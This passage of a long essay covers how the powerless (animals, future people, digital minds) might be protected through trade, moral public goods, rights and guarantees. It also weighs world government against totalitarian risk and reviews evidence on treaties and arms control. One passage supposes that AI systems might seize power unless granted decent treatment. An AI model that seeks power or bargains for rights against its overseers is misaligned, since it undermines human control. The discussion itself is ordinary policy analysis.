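The objection would matter much less if everyone with power eventually came to care about every being that can suffer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that this will happen. They ask how people might reach a "mostly great" future, one with most of the value the world could achieve, and assume that only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

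People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement is shallow because such things are useful for almost any aim. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, what they want may diverge much further. For example, a life designed for pure pleasure may look very different from one designed to fulfil a person's wishes.

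Past moral progress is also a weak guide. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't organise in this way, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future people can't complain about decisions made before they exist, and companies could design digital minds that never complain, whatever their condition. Laws against animal cruelty show that victims don't always have to speak for themselves, but those laws have not stopped factory farming.

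Better advice from AI might clear up factual mistakes, but people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Greater wealth may not help much either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. (This leaves out what they will give later or in their wills.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not act on them. Without such truths, they argue, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up with the same detailed values. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them.

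### What a caring minority can buy

They think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. Even if only a minority comes to hold the right values, it could trade with everyone else. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, if most people care little about digital minds and could treat them better at little cost, the minority who do care could pay the majority to do so.

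Whether bargains among the powerful protect those without power depends on several conditions. One is that somebody with power cares about the powerless. Suppose one person in a thousand does. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, there would be only a 1% chance that at least one of them cared. With 1,000 power-holders the chance would be 63%, and with 10,000 it would be close to certain. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who seek power may be less likely than others to care about the powerless.

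The majority must also allow the minority to pursue what it values. MacAskill points out that most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though someone who values only pleasure might consider them among the best things money can buy. Trade also achieves less if many groups value resources in proportion to their quantity, as Forethought fears they will.

The condition most relevant to the powerless is that nobody carries out threats that destroy value. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. The powerless can therefore be endangered as well as protected when someone with resources cares about them. If bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to create, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the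 future's value. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last.

MacAskill's best guess is that, even with the possibility of trade, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value if humanity survives. He put the figure below 1% in an earlier book. The new estimate excludes s-risks, which he calls a big caveat, so it leaves out what matters most to anyone whose main concern is suffering.

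### Moral public goods

Trade by a minority works best when a few people care a great deal about the powerless, but when many people each care a little, they can help by acting together. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. So if a noble values a dollar spent on themselves at 1, they value a dollar given to the peasants at 0.01, no matter who gives it.

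No noble would give alone, but if all thousand pledge to give equally, each dollar from one noble comes with 999 from the others. The peasants then get $1,000, which is worth 10 to that noble. Every noble gains, and so do the peasants, who had no power to demand anything. Relieving their poverty is a moral public good, meaning that many people want it for moral reasons and all of them are satisfied no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if they knew that everyone else would.

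Now suppose there are only 50 nobles, and each still values a dollar for themselves at 1. If all of them pledge a dollar, the peasants receive $50. Each noble values that at only 0.5, less than the dollar they give up, so none would sign. A pledge is worthwhile only if more than 100 nobles take part. The peasants could fare much better under a thousand selfish nobles than under fifty equally selfish ones.

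Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies this reasoning to a world with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Like the million galaxy owners, people choose between copies of themselves and a shared good, but they can also buy basic goods, which they soon have enough of. Each person values a dollar spent on copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

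| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Everything else | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

In this model, spreading power does nothing for the shared good unless people can also act together. Forethought therefore recommends distributing power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent states, and against one where individuals completely control their own resources.

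It argues for taxes over voluntary pledges because pledges are fragile. If 999 nobles have pledged, the last one gets 10 for each dollar by joining, but 10.99 by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay. The nobles could agree that nobody pays unless everyone signs, but then a single stubborn or confused noble would ruin the deal. If instead 900 signatures are enough and extra money does no good, a noble whose signature is decisive gains 8, while one who signs unnecessarily loses 1. Signing then makes sense only if the chance of being decisive is more than an eighth of the chance that enough others will sign anyway. Forethought found that such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions, unless the possible gains are enormous. With advanced technology, people might also alter their minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

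Taxes depend on what most taxpayers want. If only 50 of the thousand nobles cared about the peasants, the other 950 would vote against the tax. Those 50 would have to buy concessions from the rest, as in Tomasik's market.

### Doubts about spreading power

The case for spreading power depends on how people's wants change as they get richer. In Christiano's kingdom, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. One ruler who owned everything the thousand nobles had would therefore value an extra dollar for himself a thousandth as much as each noble did. He would give to the peasants without any pledge, and would keep giving until he had as much as all the peasants together. A thousand nobles acting together would stop at the same point. If welfare does rise with income in this way, concentrating wealth would not harm the peasants, as long as the ruler cared about them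 as much as an ordinary noble did.

A single ruler can even give away more than a large group would. If each person wants one unit of resources for themselves before they give anything away, and the total is 10,000 units, a single ruler would keep one and give away 9,999, while a thousand people would keep a thousand and give away 9,000. Forethought presents a general version of this case, but thinks it plausible that very rich people have values that grow in proportion to resources. It says it is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run.

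Another doubt comes from how people behave now. They rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. If they set aside a fixed share for good causes, they would not give more even if a pledge made each dollar achieve a thousand times as much. This doubt deserves more weight than the theoretical ones because it is based on observed behaviour.

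The shared good may also exclude those who most need help. Someone who values their own nation's benefit 100 times as much as a universal good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide, because having ten times as many partners does not make up for valuing the goal a hundredth as much. Humans who act together might create societies of happy humans and neglect other minds. They might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or turn large parts of space into nature reserves. Forethought thinks the reserves would have no value, but anyone who shares Tomasik's concern about wild animals might think their value would be negative.

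### Giving the powerless a voice

Lawyers or guardians could sue, vote or bargain on behalf of animals, future people and digital minds. Such a representative helps only if the powerful can't easily remove them, either because other parties would defend the position or because a constitution makes it hard to abolish. If the ecologists could dismiss the animals' representative without losing anything, the animals would be no better off.

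In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill discusses rights for digital minds. Welfare rights might protect them from suffering or let them choose to be switched off. Economic rights would let them own themselves and earn money. Political rights would include the vote. The more these rights did for digital minds, the more the powerful would have to give up. Economic rights would deprive AI companies of much of the income they expect from AI labour, and MacAskill thinks the companies will train their systems not to ask for them. Voting rights could soon give digital minds control of society, since they could multiply much faster than people.

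MacAskill thinks such rights would probably require international agreement, because a country that granted them alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage. Checking that other countries complied would be very difficult. Granting too many rights too early could also make it harder for people to keep control of AI. But AI systems that expect decent treatment and can earn a living have less reason to seize power, so the powerful might accept limited rights out of self-interest.

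### Persuading the powerful

Advocacy requires the powerful to give up less, because they help willingly once their values change. If campaigners persuaded each of the 50 nobles to value a dollar for the peasants at 0.03 instead of 0.01, a pledge by all of them would be worth 1.5 to each noble for every dollar he gave, and they would all sign. Advocates should persuade many people to care a little if they want a pledge to work, but for trade they may do better to find a few people who care enough to give up a lot.

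Tomasik thinks persuasion can benefit both sides when the audience welcomes open debate and the advocate uses evidence and argument. Deceptive images and smears can harm the people they persuade. But the people who profit most from a harm may be the least willing to listen. MacAskill suggests starting with small requests, such as asking AI companies to hire staff to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has, and governments to include even vague principles of digital welfare in their policies. Companies can easily agree to such requests, partly because the requests commit them to little.

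### Guaranteeing a minimum

The parties could also agree on a minimum standard for every deal, such as a ban on creating beings that suffer terribly. A low minimum can require little sacrifice from the other parties. On Tomasik's frontier, guaranteeing the welfarists 20 points leaves the ecologists with 96. Guaranteeing them 50 would leave the ecologists with 75, so the ecologists would resist it much harder.

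Rivals have a selfish reason to guarantee each other a minimum level of protection, since any of them might lose. That reason doesn't extend to animals, because no faction risks becoming animals. It may extend to digital minds if enough people hope to upload their own minds one day. Protections for digital minds would be difficult to enforce, since an inspector might have to examine programs on private machines. An authority strong enough to do that could also ban things that minorities value.

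MacAskill recommends that major new laws, including those on AI rights, expire unless legislators renew them, because nobody yet knows what the right rules are. But if a guarantee for those without power can expire, the powerful can end it by not renewing it. Waiting for better knowledge is risky too, because people may be less willing to settle for a modest share of resources once they are very rich. Advocates might therefore find it easiest to win a guarantee early, when they know least about which beings will need it.

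## Could global cooperation itself produce a dystopia?

An authority strong enough to protect digital minds on private machines, or to enforce a weapons ban in every country, could police many other things too. Rivals who cooperate to prevent one kind of dystopia might therefore create an authority capable of imposing another.

*Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that a world government would make nuclear war less likely, allow a single plan against pandemics, and make it conceivable to regulate technologies such as synthetic biology. But it also argues that a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe. In Ord's terms, this would be an enforced dystopia, and there would be no outside rival to defeat it.

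### Caplan's case against world government

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government, one that demands complete obedience from everyone it rules, could take over the world and last. The main totalitarian regimes of the past were fairly short-lived. Caplan describes how they ended in extracts from the chapter that he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005). Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost the Second World War. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst of the terror ended with the deaths of Stalin and Mao. The Soviet government then killed far fewer of its own people, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets.

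Caplan argues that new leaders changed course because they could see how much better people lived in freer countries. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his argument. A regime that shut out the rest of the world would fall dangerously behind its rivals. To keep up, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, and some of them lose faith in the system.

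A totalitarian world government would face no foreign armies, and it would not have to choose between allowing changes that might threaten it and falling behind rivals. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that such a government could stagnate safely, since no one could overtake it. Its officials could reject all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. New technology could also help the government stay in power, for example by extending its leaders' lives.

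North Korea doesn't fit this account well. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and handed down power twice, even though South Korea is much richer and freer. Comparison with other countries evidently doesn't reform every regime, although foreign armies still limit how far this one can spread.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork. In the chapter, the estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Since 25% of 20% is 5%, these figures imply that he puts the chance of a single world government at 20% at most.

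The jump from 0.1% to 25% doesn't show how a voluntary union would affect the risk, because a single country could also form when a dictator conquers the others, and that world would be totalitarian from the start. Ilya Somin, a law professor who also opposes world government, guesses on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that even under one, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%".

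80,000 Hours thinks Caplan's 5% figure is much too high, partly because it treats it as an estimate of the risk of perpetual rule. Its later article, *Stable totalitarianism*, puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates may not differ much.

Caplan worries most that fear will lead people to accept such a government. He thinks fascist and communist movements persuaded people that they faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert. Exaggerated alarm about climate change or engineered pandemics might lead governments to unite and watch their citizens closely. As 80,000 Hours points out, a tyrant could then take over a global institution from within, the way totalitarian parties have taken over democracies, instead of having to conquer the world.

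Caplan recommends protecting individual liberty, teaching people about past totalitarian regimes and opposing the merger of states. He also thinks inaction is underrated. He writes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich anyway, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. But this comparison is a poor guide to a danger that could destroy civilisation before anyone learned that inaction was a mistake.

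### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Civilisation survived their discovery partly because they happened to be hard to make.

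According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use a terrible weapon even if doing so greatly harmed them.

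The measures the world would need depend on the black ball. If any individual could destroy a city, every state would need extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. Stronger global governance might also be necessary, because one state that refused to police its people could endanger all the others. If the danger came from states, as with a weapon that gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, the world would need global governance but not constant surveillance of individuals.

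Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility of a black ball as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not conclude that they would be good overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life. Like Caplan, he fears that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Narrower measures could also give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines.

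Some critics doubt that mass surveillance would be necessary even against a virus that one person could release to kill billions. A contributor to the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop the virus, and doubts that any familiar kind of government would use surveillance well. Vaccines and protective equipment are much harder for a tyrant to abuse than surveillance is. But they would have to reach people in time, and they would not protect anyone from a homemade nuclear bomb.

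In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the surveillance system would have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon it was meant to stop. People would have to accept a known risk of tyranny to guard against a technology that might never exist.

### What could happen without coordination

Refusing to create any global authority is also risky, because it makes Assadi's evolutionary future more likely. A world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. Either of the first two could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that almost nobody wants. A strong advantage for defenders would let each society ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands, for instance, could keep foraging while farmers spread across the continents, because for a long time no farmers could reach them.

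Without any of these, Assadi suggests, digital minds might evolve rapidly. Their owners could copy and modify the best workers, and the minds might gradually lose whatever did not help them compete. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might lose the ability to have conscious experiences. In space, settlers who used every resource to spread further might displace those who used some for other purposes. A small advantage is enough to displace rivals if competition lasts long enough. A group that grows 0.1% faster per generation than a rival that starts at the same size will outnumber it about 22,000 to one after 10,000 generations.

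This pressure may be hard to notice today, because many people live far above subsistence and can keep up practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to select the institutions that work best at any one stage. Assadi argues that both conditions might not last if growth eventually slows or stops.

Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum on the probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. For example, if someone thinks there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing, they should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 24% or more. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. His argument assumes that an evolutionary future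 is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, which he finds plausible but does not prove.

A world government would make it possible to choose the future, but its leaders would still have to choose well. It would also have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Assadi thinks that trying to create a world government could still be unwise. He takes Caplan's warning about tyranny seriously and cites the economist Robin Hanson's concern that a government without competitors may decay. If competition drives history, deliberate attempts to stop it may also achieve little. He suggests that coordination among states may be more promising than world government.

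### Would global governance make extinction less likely?

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reported that scholars of international relations had become more interested in world government this century. Jebari and Adler argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) that some form of it would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. They define a "world system of governance" as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with authority that members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a union as closely connected as the EU.

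Such a system would reduce the risk of war between great powers, which are the only countries likely to use enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone. It would also reduce the rivalry that makes powers careless even in peacetime. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Countries that trusted each other would also respond better to shared dangers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines.

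Jebari and Adler expect a system like this to emerge because three schools of thought support this prediction. Some realists, who think states care most about survival, argue that nuclear weapons leave states unable to protect themselves alone. Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour, and one of them, Alexander Wendt, predicts that the struggle for recognition as equals will produce a world state within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to bind countries together. World trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

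This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the schools predict different systems for different reasons. They also have dissenters, such as the realist John Mearsheimer, who argues that states won't submit to institutions that stronger states use as tools, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that armed forces can now operate much further from home, but say little about his first objection.

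Another critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, thinks unity would reduce extinction risk only modestly. He argues that the US government already has reason to protect about 4% of humanity, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending dangerous rivalry, not from giving leaders more people to care about. This is a good reply, but they admit that it is hard to predict how much the risk would fall.

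Their argument is about extinction, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Caplan. They treat a world state and a loose union as similar because both would make extinction less likely, but the two might carry very different risks of tyranny. They also need the system to be stable so that extinction risk stays low, but stability is what makes a tyranny so dangerous.

Which danger matters more depends on how risky a divided world is. Jebari and Adler cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, the total risk over a thousand years would be 84%. Suppose a world government would halve the risk in each century but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25% (Caplan's estimates). The table shows the chance of avoiding both dangers for a thousand years.

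| Extinction risk per century in a divided world | Many countries | World government |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 71% |
| 5.5% | 57% | 57% |
| 17% (one in six) | 16% | 31% |

On these assumptions, a world government is the better choice only if the risk in a divided world is above about 5.5% per century. The calculation treats the two dangers as independent and equally bad. Someone who thought endless oppression was worse than extinction would accept a world government only if the risk in a divided world were higher than this. The calculation also uses Caplan's 25% without adjustment, although a carefully limited authority might be much safer than a world state created by conquest.

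### Limiting a global authority

Rivals can limit an authority's powers or give its members ways to restrain it. A treaty with one narrow purpose gives its inspectors little power to abuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds aid from those it finds trying to build weapons, but it has no army. Treaties can also be enforced with money instead of force. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should place large sums in escrow, which they could lose if they broke it.

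Narrow treaties make tyranny less likely but leave competition unrestricted in every area they don't cover. They can't ban a technology that nobody foresaw. A state that expects to gain permanent control of the world by cheating may also be willing to forfeit a compliance deposit of any size.

An authority is harder to capture when its powers are divided. Daniel Deudney, a realist whom Jebari and Adler discuss, opposes a centralised world state and would have states place their most destructive weapons under controls that require several separate authorities to agree. Suppose there are three authorities, and a tyrant has an independent 10% chance of capturing each. If all three must agree to use a weapon, the tyrant has only a 0.1% chance of controlling it, but a 27% chance of capturing at least one authority and being able to block a necessary response. If any two can act together, the tyrant's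 chances of controlling the weapon and of being able to block a response are both 2.8%. Division gives much less protection against an ideology that wins over all three authorities at once.

Expiry and review clauses help members correct mistakes before they become permanent. Under an expiry clause, an authority loses its powers on a fixed date unless its members renew them. A review clause only requires members to reconsider those powers. If decisions must be unanimous, a single member can end an expiring agreement by refusing to renew it, or block any change after a review. Neither clause helps much once a tyrant controls the vote. Expiry also weakens protection against dangerous technology, because states that expect a ban to end may prepare to break it.

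Members can monitor the authority as well as each other. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did something similar on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves, without any outside authority.

Two-way monitoring makes secret abuse harder, but inspectors can miss a well-hidden trick. In a 2015 contest that Assadi describes, programmers wrote software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate to expert readers but was designed to give false results. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real weapon, so a state could have received credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Better technology could prevent abuse or aid it. 80,000 Hours notes that reliable lie detectors might let negotiators prove their honesty, but might also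 help a regime remove officials who did not believe in its ideology. Testing the authority's own leaders would reduce that danger only if members could remove those who failed.

If people and states have a right to exit, a global authority has more reason to treat them well, and the kind of freer societies that Caplan thinks undermined past tyrannies can survive outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". But Wendt argues that a system is not stable as long as states can opt out. If individuals could make weapons of mass destruction, a single state that left and stopped policing them could endanger everyone.

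Rivals could solve part of this problem by making the ban on such weapons the only rule that no one can escape. Countries could still differ in everything else, and people could seek refuge in another country. The ban's enforcers might still use their powers to close those refuges. That danger is smaller if the weapons require rare materials or large factories, because inspectors can monitor those without monitoring everyone.

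## Which treaties and institutions have helped rivals cooperate?

Rivals have kept some agreements for more than a century without a world government to enforce them, and have broken others almost as soon as they signed them. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) lists conditions that might affect whether rivals cooperate, including tolerance, cultural exchange, democracy, trade, transparency and global governance. He offers these as ideas worth exploring and doesn't test them, but other researchers have tested several, with mixed results.

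### Tolerance and contact

Tomasik argues for tolerance using his example of a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If members of each movement came to care equally about both causes, they would choose roughly the policies that two equally strong movements would have bargained for, without anyone having to enforce a contract. Both movements should welcome this blending of values as long as it reflects their relative power, although a sect that expects its members to drift away from the faith would refuse.

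One well-studied way to build tolerance is to have members of different groups work together as equals. Tomasik cites Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), an analysis of 515 studies, for a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict, but the analysis mainly measured prejudice. A correlation of about 0.2 means that contact accounts for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice, and some of that may be because tolerant people seek out more contact. Paluck, Green and Green's *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019) found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact usually reduced prejudice in these experiments, but its effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were weaker.

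Contact is also hardest to arrange where it might matter most. In the 1990s a programme brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan, but both governments opposed it, and it closed because participants had trouble getting visas.

### Do democracies keep the peace?

Democracies fight many wars, but hardly ever against each other. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) found that a hidden cause could explain this pattern away only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but the result doesn't show why democracies keep the peace with each other.

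Tomasik suggests that elected leaders have to provide public goods, including peace. Voters may also be especially reluctant to attack other democracies. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in Britain and the United States whether their country should attack another country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the other country was a democracy. The survey described a hypothetical situation, and leaders do not always follow public opinion.

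Other researchers think something other than democracy explains the peace between democracies. In *Polities and Peace*, Farber and Gowa (1995) found this peace mainly during the Cold War, when most democracies had a common enemy. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that democracy no longer predicted peace once he accounted for open markets, economic development and shared interests. Dafoe (2011) reworked Gartzke's analysis in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* and found that democracy still predicted peace.

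The finding has limited use for rivals with opposed values because it applies only when both are democracies. Helping a rival become a democracy may also be risky. *Democratization and the Danger of War* (Mansfield and Snyder, 1995) found that countries in transition to democracy were more likely to fight than countries with stable governments, although later researchers have disputed this.

### Does trade prevent war?

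Countries that trade with each other have more to lose by fighting. *Triangulating Peace* (Russett and Oneal, 2001) studied pairs of countries over about a century. When a pair's trade was one standard deviation higher relative to the size of their economies, their risk of a military dispute was lower by roughly a third or more. But *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) looked at 1870 to 1938 and found that close economic ties made disputes more likely.

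It is hard to tell whether trade reduces conflict, since countries also trade less with those they expect to fight. *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, 2004) estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) replied that trade reduces conflict once the model properly accounts for countries' size and the distance between them.

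*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) may explain some of the disagreement about whether trade prevents war. In data from 1950 to 2000, trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but their trade with everyone else made it more likely. Suppose war with country B would end trade worth 10 to country A. If A could replace 8 of that by trading with other countries, it would lose only 2. A world with more trade is therefore not necessarily more peaceful.

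Trade has also failed to prevent some very large wars. Tomasik cites the historian Margaret MacMillan, who points out that growing interdependence didn't stop the First World War and may have fed the nationalism behind it. He guesses that any such increase in nationalism is temporary but offers no data. Overall, the evidence suggests that trade may lower the risk of war between two particular rivals, but not that it can replace an agreement.

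### Two agreements that made compliance pay

In 1648, the Peace of Westphalia ended thirty years of war in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German states. Catholic princes wanted to recover church lands that Protestants had taken, while Protestant princes wanted to keep the lands and win recognition for Calvinism. To settle most of these disputes, the negotiators agreed that whichever church had held a property or worshipped publicly in a place at the start of 1624 could continue to do so, even if the local ruler later changed religion. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants would consider religious questions separately and then have to agree, so neither could outvote the other.

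Each church was weak in some places and needed protection there, which gave it a reason to respect the other's rights elsewhere. Violations were easy to see because a ruler couldn't close a church in secret. Victims could complain to the imperial courts, and France and Sweden, which had both fought in the war, guaranteed the treaty. Some rulers still broke it. In 1731, the archbishop of Salzburg began to expel around 20,000 Protestants with far less notice than the treaty required. But the Empire had no further general war over religion before it dissolved in 1806.

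The peace protected only Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, and it left the emperor free to set religious policy in most of his own lands. Smaller sects, which had no armies to give them leverage at the talks, got no protection. Tomasik suggests that costly religious wars helped make tolerance a value, and that formal agreements can produce moral values as well as result from them. The princes probably agreed to live with each other's churches before most of them thought tolerance was a virtue.

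The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States wanted deep cuts, while the European Community was more protective of its manufacturers. China and India wanted cheap refrigerators and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. Members stopped trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in the early 1990s richer ones began paying the added expense of switching to substitutes.

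The trade ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which a country does best by joining if enough others join. Suppose staying outside saves a country 10 a year but costs it 0.2 in trade for every country that has joined. The country is better off outside until 50 others have joined, and better off joining after that.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists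 expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve because few companies made the chemicals responsible, such as CFCs, and they soon found substitutes. The American government also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same.

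### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty but dropped that demand in 1971. Both governments expected compliance to be easy because the weapons seemed to have little military use.

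The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check compliance, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders greatly expanded their weapons programme after signing. When an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in 1979, they blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

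Countries later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets from American drug companies and biodefense research.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

The American objection is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) starts from the same puzzle that Fearon found in war. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer an agreement that keeps the same balance of power for less money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they so rarely reach one, because a state can let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where other weapons are, how poor the defences are or how to reach the country's leader.

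A simplified version of their model shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. An arms race or war would leave A with 50 and B with 40, so avoiding it saves 10. A deal would give each side 50. If B cheats, it spends 1 and has a 20% chance of secretly acquiring a weapon that would raise its share to 70. If the attempt fails, B gets 40 if A catches it and 50 otherwise. Let *t* be the chance that A catches a failed attempt. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × (50 − 10*t*) − 1, or 53 − 8*t*, to B. Complying is worth 50, so B will comply if *t* is at least 37.5%.

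If A's spies and satellites are that good, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If not, B has to admit inspectors. Suppose the inspectors' findings would raise the value of an attack to A from 50 to 60. A will keep the deal only if it gets at least 60, which leaves B no more than 40. But B could get 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 − 1 = 45 by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly, so no deal satisfies both sides. If inspections raised the value of an attack only to 52, a deal would still be possible, though the inspectors would have to catch cheating somewhat more often.

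In the model, rivals can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing that would help in a war, however tempting it is to cheat. The inspections don't have to be perfect.

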